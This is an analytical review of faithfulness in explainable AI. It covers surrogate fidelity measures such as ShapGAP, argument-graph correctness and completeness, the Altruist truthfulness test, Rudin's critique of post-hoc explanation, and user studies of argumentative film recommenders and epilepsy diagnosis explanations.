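An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A bank that uses an argument graph to decide whether to change its network needs the graph to be faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because whether the explanation is faithful has legal consequences.

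Presenting an explanation as an argument makes this confusion more likely. *Altruist* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2020) mentions the philosophical view that an argument justifies something in doubt, while an explanation makes sense of something hard to understand. The refused applicant doesn't doubt that the bank refused her, and wants to know why. But when she sees "your debts are high" attacking "grant the loan", she will probably ask herself whether high debts are a good reason to refuse a loan. They are, so the graph seems right to her even if the network ignored her debts.

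Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on human judgement. People can't tell whether an explanation matches a model they don't understand, and if they understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. A test shouldn't use the correct answers either, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, although neither type of highlighting reflects how the model works.

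They also ask researchers to state which property they evaluated, but overviews of argumentative explanation don't always do this. Rago says that argumentative explanations of Bayesian and tree-based classifiers have "notable benefits" in faithfulness, but he describes no test. The papers he cites do contain different kinds of evidence, such as counts of misleading labels and a proof that a graph reproduces a forest's votes. He also calls the explanations of film-review verdicts faithful to how the reviews are aggregated, which is true by design. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* likewise promises faithful explanations from an argument layer but doesn't test any.

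### Agreement for different reasons

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this assumption held, comparing outputs would be enough, and a method would be unfaithful if it explained two models with identical outputs differently. Potyka's exact translation would then fail, because two networks can compute the same function with different neurons. Vilone and Longo's rules would pass, because they ignore the neurons. For anyone who wants to know how a network decided, these results should be reversed. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the validity of the assumption for later discussion.

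A surrogate can match a network's decisions on test data while using different criteria. Suppose a bank's test data contain only high earners from the north and low earners from the south. The network approves people with high incomes, and the surrogate approves people with northern postcodes. They agree on every test case but would disagree about a high earner from the south.

Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, propose a measure called ShapGAP that can detect this. They compute SHAP scores for both models on each of n inputs and average the distance between them:

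ShapGAP = (1/n) × Σ d( S_model(x), S_surrogate(x) )

Here S(x) is the list of feature scores for input x, and d is either the Euclidean distance or the cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their magnitudes. The scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average in the example is 0.5. For an approved applicant, the network's scores are 0.5 for income and 0 for postcode, and the surrogate's are 0 and 0.5. The Euclidean distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, for both approved and refused applicants, so ShapGAP is also about 0.71, even though the two models' outputs match perfectly.

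This result depends on how SHAP fills in the features it leaves out. The calculation above assumes SHAP draws their values independently. Another version infers the missing postcode from the known income. Income and postcode would then share the credit equally in both models, and ShapGAP would be 0.

Mariotti and colleagues tested surrogates on the breast cancer data and on German credit records. Logistic regression agreed with the black box more often than small decision trees did, but it had a much higher ShapGAP. They conclude that the trees may be the better surrogates. The trees unsurprisingly resembled the black box more, since it was a random forest. Different units may also explain part of the gap. The standard software usually scores a forest in probabilities and a logistic regression in log-odds, and Mariotti and colleagues mention no conversion. The cosine version of ShapGAP is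 less sensitive to differences in units.

DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists such comparisons in its catalogue of metrics as "internal fidelity" and traces them to 2019, when one group counted how many top features two models shared. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues (2026) ask when measurements on an open language model justify claims about a closed one. Across the eleven models they studied, agreement on answers was substantially higher than agreement on how the answers changed when one piece of the input was left out.

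When features are correlated with race, a surrogate can falsely suggest that a model discriminates, or hide that it does. US courts use the commercial COMPAS score to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives an example of the opposite error. A credit model has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score, and most members of that group in the data have low incomes, so a surrogate that uses only income matches the model well and makes it look unbiased.

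Even a surrogate that matches the model closely can predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. The surrogate had therefore lost whatever made the network better than a linear model. The loss is suspiciously large, though, because if both linear models were least-squares fits to the same data, the figures imply that a linear correction to the network would raise its 87% to about 98%.

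### Correct graphs and complete graphs

A graph can also be accurate but leave out most of the model's important effects. Potyka, Yin and Toni, in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, call a graph correct if every effect it shows exists in the model, and complete if it shows every effect that exists. They start with a simple graph that has one argument for each feature and one for each class. A feature supports a class if raising it always raises the probability of the class, and attacks the class if raising it always lowers the probability. A graph with no edges is correct because it shows no effects.

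Requiring correctness can leave a graph nearly empty. For XOR, the simple graph has no edges, since the effect of each input depends on the other. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a university degree, which helps a loan applicant with a low income but makes no difference to one with a high income.

A single feature can cause the same problem. Suppose a model predicts a weak immune system from body-mass index (BMI), and both very low and very high values raise the probability. Labelling the edge from BMI to the prediction "support" would be wrong for an underweight patient, because gaining weight would lower the risk, and "attack" would be wrong for an overweight patient, because gaining weight would raise it. Omitting the edge would imply that BMI doesn't matter.

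Potyka and colleagues fix this by splitting BMI into three arguments: below 10, from 10 to 30, and above 30. (A realistic lower limit would be much higher, but the method is the same.) The two extreme ranges can then support the diagnosis while the middle one attacks it. Similarly, a joint argument such as "her income is not high and she has a degree" can represent the effect of education.

These repairs enlarge the graph. Thirty features with three ranges each give 90 arguments, and a joint argument for every pair of ranges from different features would add another 3,915. Someone also has to find the right ranges, because labels may be wrong or missing if the ranges are too wide, and the graph grows for no benefit if they are too narrow. A random forest's thresholds show where to split a feature, but a large neural network has no such thresholds to use.

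Rago and colleagues faced the same choice when labelling influences in Bayesian classifiers, because their strict rule left many unlabelled and their looser rule mislabelled some.

Potyka and colleagues conjecture that the simple graph can be both correct and complete only if each feature always pushes the probability in the same direction, whatever the values of the other features. The exact translation of an MLP avoids this limitation because it represents every neuron, but it is no easier to understand than the network.

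### What a feature's score can guarantee

An attack or support label gives only the direction of an effect, whereas a score also gives its size. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka and colleagues define what such scores should guarantee for classifiers with continuous inputs:

- Scores are qualitatively faithful at an input if a small increase in a feature with a positive score raises the probability of the class and a small decrease lowers it. For a negative score, the effects are reversed.
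- Scores are quantitatively faithful if they also predict the size of small changes.

Let C(x) be the probability of the class, sᵢ(x) the score of feature i, and hᵢ the change in that feature. The quantitative condition is

C(x + h) = C(x) + Σ hᵢ · sᵢ(x) + e(h)

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than the change h as h approaches zero.

Potyka and colleagues' main result is that, for a differentiable classifier, only the gradient (the slopes of the output with respect to each feature) satisfies the quantitative condition. Scores that meet only the qualitative condition never have the opposite sign to the gradient. The main result is not very surprising, because the quantitative condition is essentially the definition of a gradient. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to measure a feature's impact.

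The guarantee is also local, so it may not hold for large changes. This matters to, for example, an applicant who would have to halve her debts to get a loan. In one of their examples, a classifier detects anomalies, values far from zero, by computing C(x) = φ(x²), where φ is the logistic function. At x = −0.5, the output is 0.56 and the gradient is about −0.25. If x rises by 0.1, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.025, close to the actual fall of 0.022. But if x rises to 1, the output increases to 0.73, so no single score can have the right sign for both changes. If the output never changes direction as a feature increases, the gradient's sign is reliable for changes of any size, though its magnitude may not be.

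Potyka and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP on logistic regression, whose weights show the true direction and order of the effects. On three datasets, the rank correlation between LIME's scores and the weights was at least 0.97. For SHAP, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.27. They concluded that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all.

A low correlation between SHAP scores and a linear model's weights is to be expected, and it doesn't show that SHAP or ShapGAP is wrong. When the features are independent, a feature's exact SHAP score in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with an average income gets a score of zero for income, no matter how heavily the model weighs it. However, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that for some models even exact SHAP scores mislead people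 about which features have more influence. ShapGAP would have the same flaw.

### A dispute about whether scores are truthful

Altruist uses argumentation to check whether feature scores are truthful. It reruns the model twice for each feature, first with the feature's value raised and then with it lowered. A positive score is truthful if the output rises in the first run and falls in the second, and a negative score is truthful if the opposite happens. A score of zero is truthful if the output stays within 0.01 both times.

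Mollas and colleagues illustrate the method with John, a PhD student whose paper has a predicted 25% chance of acceptance. LIME gives his height a positive score and his age a negative one. The dispute about his height goes as follows:

1. John claims that the explanation is untrustworthy.
2. The system replies that it is trustworthy.
3. John claims that the score for height is untruthful.
4. The system replies that the predicted chance rises and falls with height, as the score implies.
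5. John asks for proof in both directions.
6. The system presents the results of the two runs.

If either run fails to give the expected result, the system has no answer at the last step, so John's objection stands and Altruist removes the score. When several methods have scored the same prediction, Altruist shows the explanation with the fewest failures. The reruns alone determine the outcome, so a simple program could do the same check without using arguments. Mollas and colleagues use the arguments to justify each removal in words and to let a chatbot conduct the dispute.

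Altruist was tested on three datasets with LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when one feature's values are shuffled. For one banknote, a classifier gave an 81% probability of it being fake, and permutation importance gave a positive score to a feature called entropy. Raising the entropy lowered the probability to 9% and lowering the entropy raised it to 98%, the opposite of what a positive score implies, so Altruist removed the score. The table shows the share of scores that Altruist classed as untruthful on the banknote data.

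| Classifier | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance | Altruist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 49.8% | 37.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 40.7% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 21.5% |
| Random forest | 86.6% | 75.8% | 85.7% | 69.0% |
| Neural network | 39.9% | 44.6% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

On average across the three datasets, 43% of the scores failed. Altruist's choice had the lowest failure rate in every case compared with the three methods, twice in a tie, but this was almost guaranteed because the same test was used to select and evaluate the explanation.

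The 43% isn't an error rate, because Altruist can call a correct score untruthful. For example, a below-average income can correctly get a negative SHAP score even when a higher income would help. A forest's output also changes in steps, so a small change in a feature may have no effect even if the feature matters. LIME's result is harder to explain, since Potyka and colleagues found a perfect rank correlation between its scores and the weights of logistic regression on the same banknote data. The two studies may have used different settings. By default, LIME's software scores whether a feature's value falls within a range, and that score may not have the same sign as the effect of raising the value.

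In a revised version of the paper, Mollas and colleagues concede that SHAP doesn't assume a constant direction of effect, but say that users read its scores that way. This is a reasonable defence if the purpose is to find out how often a natural reading of a score would mislead someone, but it doesn't show that the method computed the score wrongly.

The test also makes explanations less complete in order to keep them correct. If a patient's BMI is in the healthy range, raising and lowering it may both increase the predicted risk. Neither a positive nor a negative score can then pass, and a score of zero passes only if the predicted risk barely changes. Otherwise, Altruist would remove BMI from the explanation even though it matters to the prediction.

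### Whether to explain a black box at all

Prakken and Ratsma had to answer Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of black boxes with added explanations. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. She argues that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. They also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

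She also argues that a black box often has no advantage over a simple model. On structured data with meaningful features, she finds little difference in their accuracy. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter 1% of these incorrectly, over half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

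Defenders of post-hoc graphs can answer part of this criticism. An explanation needn't imitate the whole model. For example, in the bank's forest of three trees, high debts and a missed payment always lead to refusal. That statement is exactly true of the forest, although it can't replace the forest. Potyka's translation also shows that a perfect match doesn't make a model readable. The bank can also run the surrogate and the model on each applicant and withhold the explanation when their outputs differ, although matching outputs don't show that the two reached them in the same way.

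Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks or kinds of input. For example, a surrogate might be faithful enough for applicants with low incomes but not for others. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping their models secret and sees no remedy except policy, so an auditor may have to rely on a surrogate built from a model's outputs. Rudin would call what the auditor learns a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation, and that name would suit Vilone and Longo's rules.

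Her point about accuracy is harder to answer, because researchers have tested many of these graphs on the kind of data she has in mind. In Potyka and colleagues' experiments on faithfulness, logistic regression was more accurate than an MLP on the diabetes data (76.0% against 72.1%) and less than three percentage points behind on the banknote and breast cancer data. If a bank's data are similar, it could use logistic regression instead.

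Systems with built-in graphs seem to follow Rudin's advice, since the graph computes the answer. Their defenders can add that people need to challenge decisions as well as understand them. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out that guidelines and regulations call for contestable AI, while most current approaches neglect it. People can add an objection to an argument graph and use a set rule to work out its effect. But the "needs" in the title is too strong for simple cases, because a bank using a short list of rules could delete an unfair one and run the list again.

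Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Researchers once thought attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, were inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on this. Checks on a built-in graph have to cover whatever supplies its arguments and numbers, because recomputing the answer from the graph will always give the same result. With ProtoArgNet, for example, one could hide the branch next to a bird's tail and see whether the match with the "tail" prototype changes.

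## Tests with users: recommendations and medical diagnosis

Rerunning a model can show whether an explanation matches it, but not whether people can use the explanation. In the DAX experiments, people could usually predict a network's answer from two word clouds. Other researchers have tested argumentative explanations with film viewers, who could object to a recommendation, and with epilepsy specialists, who rated the reasons given for a diagnosis.

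### How ratings pass between films, actors and genres

A recommender system predicts how much a user would like items she hasn't rated. Rago, Cocarascu and Toni (2018), in *Argumentation-Based Recommendations*, built one on an aspect-item framework, a graph that links each item to its aspects. A film's aspects are its actors, directors and genres. Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2020), in *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, simplified the method and added ways for users to object. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and the system predicts a missing one as follows:

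1. If the user has rated an aspect, such as an actor, the system uses that rating. Otherwise, the aspect's rating is (own + φ × others) / (1 + φ). Here "own" is the average of her ratings for films with that aspect, and "others" is an average for films she hasn't rated, based on similar users' ratings. The constant φ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much other users count.
2. For each type of aspect, the system averages the ratings of the film's aspects. This gives one number for its actors, one for its genres and so on.
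3. The film's predicted rating is the weighted average of these numbers. Each type has its own weight.

In the paper's example, a user has rated *My Fair Lady* 1, *The Birds* 0.4 and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* −0.8, and the system predicts her rating for *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. If we ignore other users' ratings, Audrey Hepburn gets 1 from *My Fair Lady*, drama gets 0.2, the average of all three films, and romance gets −0.8 from *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg*. The two genres average −0.3. With weights of 0.5 for actors and 0.8 for genres, the predicted rating is (0.5 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3) / 1.3 = 0.2, or three stars out of five.

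The signs of the ratings determine the edges of the argument graph. Hepburn and drama have positive ratings, so they support *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, while romance has a negative rating and attacks it. One level down, *My Fair Lady* supports Hepburn and drama, and *The Umbrellas of Cherbourg* attacks both genres.

These labels depend on whether a rating is above or below zero, but the system averages ratings. If romance had a rating of 0.8, drama's 0.2 would pull the genre average down to 0.5. The graph would still show drama as a support, but removing drama would raise the film's predicted rating.

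The accuracy results are mixed. In 2018, the system's predictions for a set of Netflix films were within one star of the true rating 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 83% to 88% for six standard methods. When Rago and colleagues retested the 2018 version with a different split of the data, which they say used more ratings for testing, it scored only 77%. The larger test set doesn't explain the drop, because the standard methods scored about the same as before. The 2020 version scored 86% on the Netflix films, close to the best rival's 88%. On the larger of two MovieLens datasets, it scored 77% and its rivals 79% to 82%.

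### What an objection changes

When a user disagrees with a prediction, the system can explain it in three formats. A table lists up to three of the film's strongest aspects with their ratings. A text gives a single chain of reasons, for example that the user would like *Breakfast at Tiffany's* because of its actors, especially Hepburn, because the user liked *My Fair Lady*. A conversation gives the same chain one step at a time, as the user asks why.

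With the text or the conversation, the user can object to a link in the chain:

- If she says that she doesn't care about a film's actors, the system lowers the weight of actors.
- If she says that she dislikes Hepburn, it records a negative rating for Hepburn.
- If she says that she dislikes *My Fair Lady*, it records a negative rating for that film.
- If the chain relies on similar users, she can say that she doesn't care what they think, and the system lowers φ.

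A rating of −0.5 for Hepburn would reduce the prediction for *Breakfast at Tiffany's* from 0.2 to about −0.38, along with the predictions for every other Hepburn film the user hasn't rated. The user could instead correct the mistake by giving the film a low rating, but the system would then pass that rating on to drama and romance as well as to Hepburn.

Rago and colleagues present proofs that each objection changes the ratings in the intended direction, but one of the proofs has a gap. Suppose a user has rated one drama −0.5, and similar users' ratings average 0.9 and 0.8 for two dramas she hasn't rated. If φ is 1, drama's rating is (−0.5 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.175. She then objects that she dislikes the drama averaging 0.9, and the system records her rating as −0.1. Her own average rises to −0.3 and the average from other users becomes 0.8, so drama's rating rises to 0.25 even though she said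 she dislikes a drama. The guarantee does hold when she changes an earlier rating or rates an aspect directly.

The text can also give the wrong reason, because a summary of the graph can be unfaithful even though the explanation is intrinsic. Rago and colleagues intend the text to name the type of aspect with the biggest effect, but their formula picks the type with the highest average and ignores the weights. In their Netflix test, genres had a weight of 0.8, and actors and directors had 0.1 each. Suppose a film's actors average 0.6 and its genres and directors 0.5. The user would read that the system recommended the film because of its actors, although the genres contributed 0.40 to the prediction and the actors only 0.06. If she replied that she didn't care about actors, the prediction could fall only from 0.51 to about 0.50.

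### Three formats and 51 film viewers

Rago and colleagues recruited 75 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 70 films to rate. The system then showed each participant up to three films it predicted they would like and up to three it predicted they would dislike. Anyone who disagreed with a prediction saw explanations of it in two formats. This left 51 people. The other 24 had rated too few films, agreed with the predictions or, in one case, given nonsensical answers. Of those who remained, 32 saw the table and the text, and 19 saw the text and the conversation, in varying order.

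| Measure | Change after the first explanation | Difference between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the correct account of how the system works from nine options | more correct answers (p < 0.001) | none found |
| Feeling that one understands the system | no significant change | text above table, possibly by chance |
| Trust in the recommendations | increase (p = 0.017) | none found |

Participants slightly preferred the table to the text, and the text to the conversation. Some said they wanted all the information at once. This goes against the idea that people would rather receive an explanation as a dispute, although 18 of the 19 conversations included at least two replies from the user. Rago and colleagues also point out that people paid per task have a reason to prefer the quicker formats. The sample was also small. If all 19 participants had chosen between two of the formats, at least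 15 would have had to pick the same one for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

In further user studies reported in *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues, 2021), people generally preferred more information, but their tastes varied. Results for conversation are more favourable in the dissertation *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, which reports that exchanging questions and answers with a recommender can improve how users rate its transparency and their trust in it.

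The film experiment measured preference, trust and a limited kind of understanding. The correct option in the question on understanding was that the system infers which aspects participants like from their own ratings and those of similar users. Participants could have picked it from the wording alone if they had just read that they liked Hepburn because they liked *My Fair Lady*. No group received a non-argumentative explanation, so a plain sentence about how the system works might have done equally well.

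Participants had no way to detect an unfaithful explanation, such as one that attributed a recommendation to the actors when it came mainly from the genres. Their trust rose even though they had all just disagreed with at least one prediction, but the experiment can't show whether the system deserved that trust. Rago and colleagues did not test whether people's objections led to better recommendations, leaving that for a larger study.

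### Argumentation inside matrix factorization

Matrix factorization, a popular recommendation method, learns a list of numbers, or vector, for every user and every item. It predicts a rating by multiplying the user's vector and the item's vector entry by entry and adding up the results, a calculation called the inner product. The predictions are hard to explain because the entries don't correspond to named features.

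Zhong and Negre (2024), in *When factorization meets argumentation*, learn vectors for features such as actors and genres rather than for items. The inner product of a user's vector and a feature's vector is the user's predicted rating for that feature. As in the aspect-item framework, positive ratings become supports, negative ones become attacks, and a weighted average gives the rating for the item. But this system learns each user's weights from data and adjusts the user's vector to the context, such as whether she is at home or out.

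Zhong and Negre tested it on Yelp reviews of bars and restaurants and on usage records from Frappé, an app recommender. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Uses context | Yelp | Frappé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-item framework | no | 1.398 | 1.171 |
| Matrix factorization | no | 1.181 | 0.876 |
| NeuMF, a neural version | no | 1.171 | 0.684 |
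| Zhong and Negre, without context | no | 1.143 | 0.695 |
| ECAM-NeuMF | yes | 1.110 | 0.560 |
| Zhong and Negre, with context | yes | 1.103 | 0.515 |

The full system had the lowest error on both datasets, so building in argumentation didn't reduce accuracy here. Its lead over the aspect-item framework is partly due to the set-up, because Zhong and Negre gave that method the same fixed weight for every type of feature but let their own system learn from the data. Personal weights helped little, as giving all users equal weights raised the error by only 0.0002 on Yelp and 0.01 on Frappé.

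Zhong and Negre's system is more accurate, but its explanations are shorter. A user of the aspect-item recommender who asks why it predicts that she likes Hepburn can learn that she liked *My Fair Lady*. In Zhong and Negre's system, the answer is an inner product of two vectors whose entries mean nothing to her. The calculations have an explicit meaning only from the feature ratings onwards, although Zhong and Negre write that all of them do. The user can still object to a feature, and lowering its rating always lowers the item's rating. Zhong and Negre did not test the explanations on users, though they plan to.

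### Eight doctors judge the reasons for a diagnosis

A doctor is a less reliable judge of a diagnosis than a viewer is of her own taste in films. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to judge diagnostic explanations in cases where patients had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, syncope (fainting) and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. The physicians were experienced in telling these apart but had little experience with AI.

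The diagnostic model was a Bayesian network with 36 variables for risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Liedeker and colleagues put the output of standard explanation methods into three sentence templates. For a patient with syncope, the results included:

- Attribution: the patient very likely has syncope, because the episodes occur only while standing or walking and lying down can relieve the symptoms.
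- Counterfactual: if the EEG showed signs typical of epilepsy and the episodes didn't start only while standing or walking, an epileptic seizure would be the most likely diagnosis.
- Exclusion: an epileptic seizure is very unlikely, because the episodes have no clear triggers and the EEG shows no signs typical of epilepsy.

The counterfactual and exclusion explanations each had a second sentence about psychogenic seizures. Liedeker and colleagues call all three types argumentative because each states reasons for a conclusion. None uses an argumentation framework, so the experiment tests explanations worded as arguments, not argumentation graphs.

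For each of ten real cases, the physicians read a short report, gave their own diagnosis and explained it. They then rated each generated explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it was comprehensible, plausible and complete, and whether they would use a similar one with a colleague. Interviews followed.

The attribution explanations did best overall, with the clearest lead in plausibility. Ratings for completeness were moderate at best, and most physicians would not have used any of the three types with a colleague. Liedeker and colleagues describe some of the differences as significant but report no statistical test, and eight people are too few for a firm conclusion.

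The exclusion explanations most resemble an argument between rival views, and Liedeker and colleagues designed them to reflect the way doctors rule out diagnoses. The physicians rated these explanations below the simpler attributions, even though the physicians' own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses. Length may have contributed to the lower ratings, since the templates have two features for attributions and four for the other types, although Liedeker and colleagues write that all the explanations had the same number.

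In the interviews, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous it was. In their own explanations, they often wrote that a case was typical of a diagnosis, which none of the templates could express.

### Plausible by design

The attributions' high plausibility ratings are hard to interpret because of how the attributions were constructed. Liedeker and colleagues started with the two features that LIME ranked as most important for the prediction. They then replaced any feature that medical experts hadn't marked as relevant to the diagnosis with a lower-ranked one that the experts had marked. This makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful. If the network had based a diagnosis on an irrelevant feature, the replacement would have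 hidden this from the physician.

The physicians couldn't have noticed, because they saw only the case reports and the finished explanations. They could still notice mistakes about the patient. In the syncope case, for example, one physician listed triggers among the reasons for the diagnosis, whereas the generated explanation stated that there were no clear triggers. Such a disagreement can reveal a wrong fact or a doubtful judgement, but not that an explanation misdescribes how the network used the facts.

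The experiment measured how good the physicians found the explanations and how willing they were to use them. Trust came up in the interviews, but the experiment did not test whether the physicians understood the network. It also did not measure whether the explanations affected their decisions, because they gave a diagnosis only before seeing the explanations. There was little room for improvement anyway, since all the physicians gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

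### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

The physicians in this experiment judged arguments for a diagnosis that the system had already chosen. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want systems to present several hypotheses instead, with the evidence for and against each. Miller introduced this approach, called evaluative AI, in 2023. Its supporters worry that people who see a recommendation first will rely on it too much or dismiss it without enough thought.

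Yin and colleagues propose a QBAF with weighted edges. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. A gradual semantics gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each and a bronchodilator 0.31. A doctor could change a score or add evidence, and the system would recompute the ranking.

This position paper argues for a research programme and provides no evidence that doctors would make better decisions this way. A ranking may also bring back the problem it is meant to solve, because a doctor in a hurry could treat the top entry as a recommendation, even though Yin and colleagues say that the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision.

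One of their proposed guarantees is also too strong. They want a hypothesis never to drop in rank when evidence for it is given more weight, and they write that several existing semantics ensure this. But the same evidence can support two hypotheses to different degrees. Suppose viral pneumonia ranks first and bacterial pneumonia second, and fever supports the first slightly and the second strongly. Giving fever more weight strengthens both hypotheses, and bacterial pneumonia can then rank first. This change is reasonable, so the guarantee would need an exception for shared evidence.

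### What user studies can and cannot show

User studies can show whether people understand an explanation, which format they prefer and whether they object when given the chance. Ratings alone can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but researchers can learn more about this by separately establishing facts about the model and testing people on them.

Researchers testing the film recommender could ask participants to predict how an objection would change its output before showing them the result. Someone who had read that a film was recommended because of its actors would expect a large change after saying that she didn't care about actors. If the recommender's prediction only moved from 0.51 to 0.50, she and the researchers would learn that the explanation had misled her.

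In the medical case, researchers could train a model with a known flaw, such as relying partly on which hospital wrote the report. One group of doctors would see explanations that reveal the flaw, a second would see plausible explanations that hide it, and a third would see only the prediction. All of them would give a diagnosis before and after seeing the model's output, on cases that include some of its mistakes. If the plausible explanations led more doctors to adopt those mistakes, higher ratings for those explanations would be a warning sign.

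Better diagnoses would be a good reason to use an explanation, but they wouldn't prove it faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting example shows. A faithful graph might also be too large to help a doctor.
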